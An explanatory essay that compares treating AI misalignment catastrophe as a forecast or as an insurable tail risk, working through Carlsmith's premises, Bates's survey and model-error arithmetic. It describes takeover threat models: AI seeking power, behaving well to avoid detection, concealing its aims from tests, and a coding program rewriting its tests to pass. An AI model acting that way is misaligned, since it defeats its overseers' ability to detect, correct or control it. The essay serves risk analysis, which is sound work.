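# AI misalignment risk: a catastrophe to forecast or a low-probability tail event?

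## Two ways to treat a possible catastrophe

An artificial intelligence system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A small example would be a coding program that, asked to make a piece of software pass its tests, rewrites the tests. The larger worry is that a future system that outdoes people at planning, persuasion and engineering could be misaligned, and that humans might then die out or permanently lose control of their future. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about how likely it is and about what sort of claim they are making. Some predict the catastrophe and expect to be judged on that prediction. Others make no prediction, but hold that the chance is too large, or too poorly known, to leave without protection.

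House fires are a familiar example of the difference. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* reports about 343,000 residential building fires in the United States in 2024, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Inventory Estimate* gives 146.7 million housing units for the same year. Roughly 1 home in 430 therefore has a fire in a year, though one fire in a block of flats can reach several homes. Insurers cover ordinary houses at odds like these without anyone taking the policy as a prediction of fire, but a neighbour would have no good grounds, at the same odds, for saying that the house was going to burn.

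A worse house might have decayed wiring and an owner who leaves pans on the stove. The neighbour and the insurer's surveyor both put the chance of a serious fire within ten years at 60%. The neighbour responds by telling the street that the house will burn. The insurer responds by writing a policy at a steep premium, with a discount if the owner rewires. If ten years pass without a fire, the neighbour's prediction was wrong, but the insurer has nothing to retract because the owner received the ten years of protection they paid for.

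| | The neighbour predicts | The insurer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The house will burn, or will burn by a given date with a given probability | A fire is likely enough, and costly enough, to justify protection |
| Evidence | Reasons to expect this fire, and the neighbour's record on earlier predictions | Fires in similar houses, the size of the loss, and how much about the wiring nobody knows |
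| A year without fire | Counts against the prediction, heavily if the neighbour expected a fire soon | Counts for little, since most covered houses never burn |
| Action | Get people out, or remove whatever will start the fire | Pay for cover and precautions in proportion to the possible loss |

Suppose people on the street give even odds to two theories: the wiring is so bad that the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, or the house is ordinary and the chance is 1 in 430. One year without a fire lowers the probability of the first theory from 50% to about 33%, and five years lower it to about 3%. If the first theory is instead that the house is ten times as dangerous as an ordinary one, five years without a fire only lower its probability from 50% to 47%. A few quiet years therefore barely weaken the case for insurance. For the same reason, someone who overrates a small risk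 can go on overrating it for a long time before experience corrects them.

Governments already do a lot of planning the way insurers do. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses "reasonable worst-case scenarios", the worst plausible version of each danger after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), a companion exercise by the UK Health Security Agency, describes such scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", though both exercises still estimate how likely each scenario is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for advanced AI, in which analysts invent and refine catastrophic scenarios and underwriters then estimate how likely and how damaging each one would be. They worry mainly that people infer future dangers only from past ones, and so never write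 down the scenarios that most need estimates.

### What would count as the catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. The definition covers two quite different outcomes but leaves out mass death short of extinction, which many people picture when they hear "catastrophe".

Extinction is the most demanding of these outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain what would kill the survivors. Permanent disempowerment is the loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, with no realistic way to regain it. People could remain numerous and prosperous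 throughout. It could also begin without a disaster, if institutions handed one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody could take the decisions back. Mass death is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors can never recover.

Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into two parts. One is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it ends in permanent loss. The other is the chance of permanent loss without any such catastrophe. They give no numbers, but a made-up example shows why the split matters. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 90% chance that humanity recovers from it, and a 3% chance of slow disempowerment without a catastrophe, the existential risk is 10% × 10% + 3%, or 4%. Someone with these beliefs could report "the risk from AI" as either 10% or 4%.

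Published estimates constantly mix these outcomes, and "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a speculative essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would probably kill a large fraction of people but that extinction is unlikely. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared AI with several sets of historical events and also found the odds of AI gaining control over the world to be well above the odds of extinction.

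Estimates of AI risk can also cover different causes. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay disputing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance of AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. Only the 2.6% is an estimate of misalignment risk. People in the field often ask one another for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom, but the answer means little unless the speaker specifies the outcome, its cause and the time frame.

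### The vocabulary of odds

The figure of 1 home in 430 is a frequency, which anyone can check by counting fires. A probability can also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is about something that will happen once or not at all. For example, a traveller is 30% confident that her train will be late if she thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar when it is. Every probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, because nobody has past cases to count.

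People usually start an estimate by counting past cases anyway. The set of cases they count is the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. For a house fire, the obvious reference class is all homes. But the U.S. Fire Administration attributes 46.7% of residential building fires to cooking, so a household that never cooks belongs in a different class, where the base rate is nearer 1 in 800. Both base rates are correct, so choosing between them takes judgement, and with AI that choice can determine the estimate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the observation that the base rate for human extinction is zero. Someone who counted how many species have gone extinct would instead start close to 100%.

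Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so one dry day after a 70% forecast shows almost nothing about the forecaster. If someone gives a 70% chance that civilisation will be destroyed and it survives, that single outcome shows about as little about how well calibrated they are.

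Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, another post on the forum, gives the example of a flood policy with a 10% chance of paying out £600. The expected loss is £60, so an insurer who charges £100 makes £40 on average. If floods strike independently, a firm with only ten policies still has a 26% chance of losing money, because two or more claims would cost at least £1,200 and its income is £1,000. A firm with a hundred policies loses money only if seventeen or more customers claim, and the chance of that is about 2%.

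The comparison between AI and a burning house is imperfect here, because humanity has nobody to pool its risk with, and nobody would be left to collect after an extinction. Even for smaller disasters, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of the most advanced AI, and recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster occurs. "Covering" an existential risk therefore has to mean preventing it, by testing systems before release, limiting what they may do, or building them more slowly. Insurers have done this kind of work before. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts that when electricity brought new fire hazards into homes, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the hazards and certify products.

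A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. Wealth has a fat tail and height does not. A billionaire who walks into a room of a hundred people owns nearly all the wealth in the room, while the tallest person alive would hardly change the average height. Pandemics are more like wealth because each infection produces more infections, and *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) uses COVID-19 to argue that a single-number forecast is a poor tool for fat-tailed losses. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) notes that a "war" can mean 200 casualties or a million, so the probability of a war leaves out most of what a planner needs to know. Neither paper is about AI, and whether losses from AI also have a fat tail is a separate question.

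### Size and kind

People often use "rare" and "low-probability" interchangeably without noticing. An event is rare if it has seldom or never happened, while its probability is a judgment about how likely it is to happen in the future. In 1968 nobody had ever walked on the Moon, but that was a bad reason to bet against a landing in 1969. Human extinction has never happened either, but its probability over the coming century could still be 0.1%, 10% or 90%, and the historical record alone is not enough to determine which.

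People also disagree about which of those numbers are low. Whether 10% seems low depends on the outcome, and a 10% chance of a plane crash would be terrifying. The UK government's risk register labels a likelihood of 5–25% "High", usually over five years. A 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would be about 0.7% in any five-year period, which falls in the second-lowest of the register's five bands. If the same 10% were spread over only the next ten years, it would be about 5% in five years, at the bottom edge of "High". People who agree on the 10% figure can therefore still disagree about whether they face an emergency.

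People still disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book the essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* criticizes, think everyone will almost certainly die if developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, so they want a global ban on building it. The essay's 2.6% estimate is much lower, but it is still far above one in a million, a level of risk that people routinely act against, according to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*.

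Researchers can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to treat it as a forecast or as a risk to guard against. Suppose two researchers both say 10%. The first attaches a date and publishes the number alongside a hundred other forecasts so that it can be scored. The second means only that 10% is too high to go without precautions, and would say the same of 5%. A critic who declares both refuted after five years without a catastrophe has misunderstood the second. People who warn of catastrophe make a similar mistake if they say it *will* happen, retreat to "might" when questioned, and return to "will" once the questioning stops.

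On the forecast view, AI catastrophe is a prediction that its proponents should argue for and let others judge. On the tail-risk view, it is an unlikely but extreme loss, worth insuring against even without predicting that it will happen. Critics of both views hold that nobody can produce estimates for such an unfamiliar event that are good enough to guide policy. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* puts the limit of useful forecasting at about five years.

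## The case for treating AI catastrophe as a forecast

The boldest forecast about AI is in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They predict that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, humans will go extinct. They are about as confident of this as anyone would be that jumping from an aeroplane without a parachute is fatal, so "tail risk" would be an odd description of the outcome they expect. They give no date, and the ban they want would leave the prediction untested.

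Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI systems. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and they cannot reliably determine its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and it gave people a liking for sugar and sex. Once people had the technology, they made calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. A superintelligence could likewise have preferences that match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has new options.

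Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost any such preferences would be fatal. Most goals are easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the system off (a thesis called instrumental convergence). People use those same resources and would try to switch the system off. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot describe how the AI would win, but an amateur facing a top chess program can safely predict a loss without being able to predict the program's moves.

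They also argue that developers get only one real attempt. Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Developers can do this with weak AI systems, but if the first system able to overpower humanity fails, nobody will be left to fix it. Some reviewers, among them Clara Collier in the magazine *Asterisk* and the philosopher Will MacAskill, objected that this argument depends on a sudden leap in ability. If progress is gradual, developers will see failures in systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. But even gradual progress produces a first system that could overpower humanity, so seeing those earlier failures helps only if the lessons carry over to that system.

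Another dispute is about how far a system's goals would have to be from ours to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care so little about disempowering humanity that its other goals outweighed the harm. Thorstad grants that simple systems go wrong in training. For example, one that learned to open chests with keys then hoarded keys and ignored the chests. But he expects fewer such errors from systems trained on nearly all of human knowledge, and cites a chatbot that refused, when he asked, to give everyone tumours in order to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the system can recognise the right answer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could do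 that, but doubt that it would care.

The sceptical essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gets its 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities. It estimates a 90% chance that developers build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30% that better techniques also fail, 40% that near-misses don't prompt a shutdown, and 80% that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone. Keeping the first and last figures but raising the middle three to 95% each gives 62%. So most of the gap between the essay and the book comes from disagreement about how well people will train, repair and restrain these systems.

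### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known calculation of this kind. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true.

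| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
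| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a safe system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. Liability, regulation and concern for their own safety would also give developers reason to hesitate before releasing a doubtful system. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing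 control. The world might respond effectively after a disaster of that size.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new probabilities for the premises, but small changes to them would be enough to produce that figure. For example, 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10.4%. A shorter version of the argument appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Its conclusion, quoted in Carlsmith's post *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, also gives a figure above 10%.

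Other people have put their own numbers into the argument. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did so before looking at Carlsmith's, and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, or perhaps 4% on reflection. Soares got at least 77% from three premises: 85% that the systems become feasible by 2070, 95% that safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones, and 95% that catastrophe follows. Carlsmith's estimates in his own three-premise version were 65%, 35% and 20%. The two differ only modestly on whether the systems will be feasible by 2070, but if they are, Soares thinks catastrophe is about 90% likely and Carlsmith about 7%. This is partly because Soares expects governments and companies to respond so poorly that humanity could fail even if alignment were not especially hard.

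Carlsmith is unsure of his own estimate. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also doubts that his premises are precise enough for a prediction market. But he chose the year 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, which makes his estimate closer to a forecast than to insurance against an unlikely event.

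### How humanity might survive

An argument like Carlsmith's leads the reader to look for a weak premise. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask the sceptic to explain how humanity survives. Their argument has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the premises, and the paper describes four main ways to do so.

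Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that scientific difficulty will prevent an AI catastrophe. They argue that AI can help to improve AI, and that millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. A shortage of training data could hold developers up for decades, but an obstacle would have to last for millennia to prevent catastrophe this way.

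Humanity might instead ban the research, but governments do not agree that the danger is real, and each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. A bad accident could change their minds, but one terrible enough to persuade everybody is less likely than the small accidents that would not. Even large death tolls do not always lead to bans. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year and remain legal.

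Companies want AI workers that help them beat their rivals, so if powerful systems do arrive and one leaves people alone, its developer would build a more useful one. A system might leave people alone without being benevolent, for example if it worked only on pure mathematics or left for space. Systems that stayed involved in human affairs would compete with people for resources and control.

The remaining hope is that people will detect and disable dangerous systems. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a tired supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks build up over time. If oversight held the chance of disaster to 0.1% a year, the total chance would be about 4% over the 44 years from 2026 to 2070 and about 95% over 3,000 years.

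To combine the stories, Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each one fails, assuming that the ones before it have failed, and multiply those chances. If every story has a 50% chance of working, the probability that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. They consider 90% too optimistic because every story has problems, and they conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives an 80% chance to a permanent halt in AI progress still needs to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%.

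This forecast is weaker than it looks beside Carlsmith's. His 5% covers the period to 2070, while theirs covers thousands of years, over which even very small annual risks add up to a large one. A sceptic also doesn't have to defend a single story. Someone who gives each of the four a 50% chance is almost 94% confident of survival. But under this argument, a sceptic can't dismiss the danger while having no opinion about alignment, oversight, bans or the limits of the technology.

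### The trouble with multiplying

Someone who knows nothing about AI and answers "50%" to every question would get a 6.25% chance of destruction from four questions about survival stories, but 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises. The second estimate is three quarters lower even though the person has learned nothing new.

Carlsmith knew that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53%, and twelve to 28%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who pictures a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage might give the fifth premise more than 40%.

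*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that the premises lead readers to picture one AI system and ask whether it will take over. Safety may instead require that nobody deploys a system that would take over. If twenty developers each ran an independent 3% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 46%.

The premises also leave out other routes to disaster. A company might deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for these routes. A commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought this adjustment far too small, since 5% implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

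Carlsmith replied, correctly, that refusing to split a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. His three-premise version also gives about 5%. This is some reassurance, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

Breaking a forecast into more steps does not always lower the estimate, and later adjustments can matter more than the steps. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes an estimate built from eleven claims. Multiplying their probabilities gave about 37.5%. The author thought this was too high and discounted it for possible biases, which cut it by a factor of eleven to 3.38%. A year later the estimate was 17.42%. With changes this large, the two decimal places mean very little.

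### Bates's 1.6%

Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that multiplying single best guesses makes the danger look too large. He surveyed 42 people, mostly from online communities that worry about AI, with questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that somebody builds human-level AI and set no deadline. The typical answers multiplied to 18.7%, and the typical direct estimate of the overall risk was 23.2%.

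He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, and multiplied them. About 51% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The results skew low because a single low answer makes the product small. If one premise gets 10%, the product cannot exceed 10%. Bates summarized the results with a geometric mean, a kind of average that very small values pull down strongly, and got 1.6%.

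Critics objected to that choice of average, and their objection is strong. In 7.6% of the simulations, the risk was above 35%. If that share is the probability that we live in such a world, the overall risk must be at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, even if every other world has no risk. The ordinary average of the simulations is about 9.7%.

Bates defended himself with an example about wiring. Suppose a house has a 50% chance of fire each year if an electrician called Smith wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. The owner should find out who did the work, because the two cases call for quite different precautions. This is good advice, and it supports his recommendation to spend more on finding out whether AI is dangerous. But if Smith wired half the houses in a town, every hundred houses would have about 25 fires a year. Bates's kind of average would predict 9, so an insurer who used it to set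 premiums would soon go bankrupt.

The random mixing is also a problem because people who are optimistic about one premise are often optimistic about others, and the simulations break that link by combining answers from different people. Bates acknowledged that his method is very fragile when answers are related in this way. It also gives a few extreme respondents a lot of influence. When he removed outlying answers, even the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Almost all respondents put the risk above 1.6%. The survey shows that people who share a model of AI risk can give a huge range of answers, but it gives little reason to believe the true figure is below 3%.

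### What would test the forecast early

Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after it came true, so forecasters who want to be judged have to predict an earlier event. Carlsmith's table includes one such event. His original numbers imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. His estimate of existential catastrophe should also rise as his premises come true. If the first two did, the remaining numbers would put the risk at about 10%. If the third did as well, the risk would be 25%, and after the trillion-dollar disaster it would be 38%.

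The forecast is hard to test because the disaster could take decades to come. A 13.5% chance spread evenly from 2021 to 2070 is only about 1.5% in any five years, so five years without such a disaster would be almost no evidence against the forecast.

Forecasters disagree about how many smaller failures would come before damage on that scale. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", failures serious enough to alarm people. Soares thinks only a narrow range of systems would be capable enough to do great harm but weak enough for people to stop. A huge disaster that people managed to contain would therefore fit Carlsmith's view better. A long period without serious failures would fit Soares's view, but also the view that there is nothing to fear.

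Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, because an open attempt to gain power would risk detection. That could be true, but someone who counts even good behaviour as evidence of concealed misalignment is no longer making a prediction, since nothing the system does could count against the claim.

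Forecasters could avoid this by making predictions about many smaller questions. For example, they could predict how often a technique that removes unwanted behaviour from one generation of AI systems will fail on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests that this should happen often, while someone who expects alignment to succeed should predict that it will be rare. If pessimists gave each trial an 80% chance of failure and optimists gave it 20%, seven failures in ten independent trials would shift the odds by a factor of 256 in the pessimists' favour. Seven successes would shift the odds by the same factor in the optimists' favour.

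Even a perfect record on such questions would not test the last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The record would cover only systems too weak to overpower humanity, and they are forecasting what happens once a system is strong enough to do so.

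## The case for treating AI catastrophe as a tail risk

Someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong can still want protection against the catastrophe they predict. Some doubt about one's own reasons for feeling safe is enough. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for this kind of doubt. The formula applies to scientific reports that put the chance of some disaster at, say, one in a billion. That figure is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is right, and the argument might be wrong.

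Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the chance that it contains a serious mistake. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is mistaken, which is usually well below 100% because a bad argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

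Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is wrong. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from model error, the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues thought a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake was rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The actual yield was 15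 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

### The collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars still exist. A 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State below two in a billion per year.

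That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw. People could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. But their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

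The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a further fear, that it would create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Any black hole the collider made should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to swallow the Earth, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

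Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with a world population of 6.5 billion at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume that without a further argument. They stressed that the numbers were illustrations, but concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

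Some readers of Bruce Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) objected. One proposed the "pencilet," the idea that dropping a pencil fast enough turns all matter into pencil. If physicists have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about this, and we make up a 10% chance of disaster if they are, dropping a pencil becomes an unacceptable risk. Ord and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. Nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel.

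Another reader made a better objection, that P(not A) and P(X|not A) are nearly impossible to determine. The formula shows that 10⁻⁴⁰ was a far too confident estimate, because anyone who took it at face value had to be almost completely certain of the physics. It does not show that the collider was dangerous.

### The formula applied to AI

The same arithmetic applies to both reassuring and alarming arguments about AI. The probabilities below are only illustrative, and those in the first row come from Ord and colleagues' example.

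| Argument | Risk if sound | Chance it is sound | Risk if unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| Reassuring argument about AI | 1 in a billion | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alarming argument about AI | 90% | 20% | 2% | 19.6% |
| The same argument, less credible | 90% | 5% | 2% | 6.4% |

The reassuring argument cannot bring the total risk below 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. Lowering its estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference to that total. A developer's report that its newest model is safe is limited in the same way.

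A second argument would help if it could hold even when the first was wrong. If it also had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the two were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time and the total would drop to 0.01%. But arguments about AI are often less independent than they look. A developer might cite a system's good behaviour in tests and the harmless reasoning it writes down while working, but both could be misleading if the system were concealing its aims. AI also has no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, because nothing comparable has already happened in nature.

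The alarming argument puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 90%. Someone who thinks the argument is 80% likely to be wrong, and would otherwise put the risk at 2%, still gets a total of 90% × 20% + 2% × 80%, or 19.6%. Nearly all of that comes from an argument they think is probably wrong. Even if they give the argument only a 5% chance of being sound, the total is 6.4%. Refuting most of the case for doom is therefore not enough to make this person's estimate of the risk small.

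Doubt about the arguments also counts against the pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain of catastrophe, so almost any chance that their argument is wrong must lower their estimate. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for model error moves extreme estimates towards the middle, whether they are high or low.

A pessimist also can't justify a 5% probability of catastrophe just by inventing a frightening argument. If fifty people tell incompatible stories about how the world will end this year, they can't each have a 5% chance of being right, because the total would be 250%. The tail-risk view therefore still depends on the quality of the arguments discussed in the previous section, though they don't need to be as strong as they would to support a forecast of catastrophe.

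### Fat tails and quiet records

Disasters vary in size, though the discussion so far has treated catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't. How quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger determines how much anyone can learn from experience. In a simple power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum is 1/x^α, where α is the tail exponent. A lower α means a fatter tail.

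If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, so very large losses add little to the average. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare, so each tenfold step in size adds the same amount to the average, and the average is infinite if losses have no upper limit.

In their paper on COVID-19, Taleb and colleagues use an exponent of about 1.13 as an example. With that exponent, the true average loss is about 8.7 times the minimum. Only 1 disaster in about 2,450 causes a loss more than a thousand times the minimum, but these account for 41% of all losses. A record of a hundred disasters has a 96% chance of containing none of them, and the average loss in records without any is only about 5.2 times the minimum. Taleb and colleagues say it would take 10¹⁴ observations to make this sample average as reliable as one from 30 observations of something that follows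 a bell curve, as height roughly does.

People should therefore expect a quiet record before a very large loss. Economic data from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that the period became known as the "great moderation". Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that this calm misled people who relied on past statistics before the crash of 2008.

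It is harder to say whether losses from AI have a fat tail. Growth can produce one. Suppose a loss grows to e^r times its starting size, and the chance that r exceeds any value y is e^(−λy), which is a thin-tailed distribution. The chance that the loss exceeds x times its starting size is then 1/x^λ, a power law. A small error in the growth rate leads to a very large error in the predicted loss. This could apply to AI because one system can run as millions of copies, which could all share the same fault.

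That is a reason to suspect a fat tail, but nobody has measured one. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically how small fluctuations near a threshold could cause sudden jumps with heavy-tailed damage, but notes that data are scarce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) assumes fat tails and argues that alignment research must limit the worst cases rather than report average performance. It compares this with nuclear safety but adds that part of the danger from AI is adversarial, a difficulty nuclear engineers mostly don't face, since an AI system might look for gaps in its own safety case.

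Taleb and colleagues think statisticians can often estimate a tail exponent well even when they can't estimate the average. This works for pandemics because large ones spread in much the same way as small ones. It is less promising for AI, since a takeover would not simply be a bigger version of a chatbot giving bad advice. The number of deaths also can't exceed the world's population, so the power law has to stop there. The risk of extinction is the probability of reaching that limit, and a long list of minor accidents does little to help estimate it.

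Insurers are already wary of much smaller AI losses than a catastrophe would cause. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Treating a risk as an insurance problem therefore does not guarantee that anyone will sell the insurance, though these exclusions are not evidence about extinction.

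### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe whose probability they can't estimate precisely. Drawing on 22 studies, he guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. The uncertainty in these figures, which he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", was central to his argument.

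Suppose future growth in consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, few or none of which will be extreme. They can't rule out a very wide curve, so they have to average over many possible widths. This averaging produces a distribution with fat tails, even though each bell curve has thin ones.

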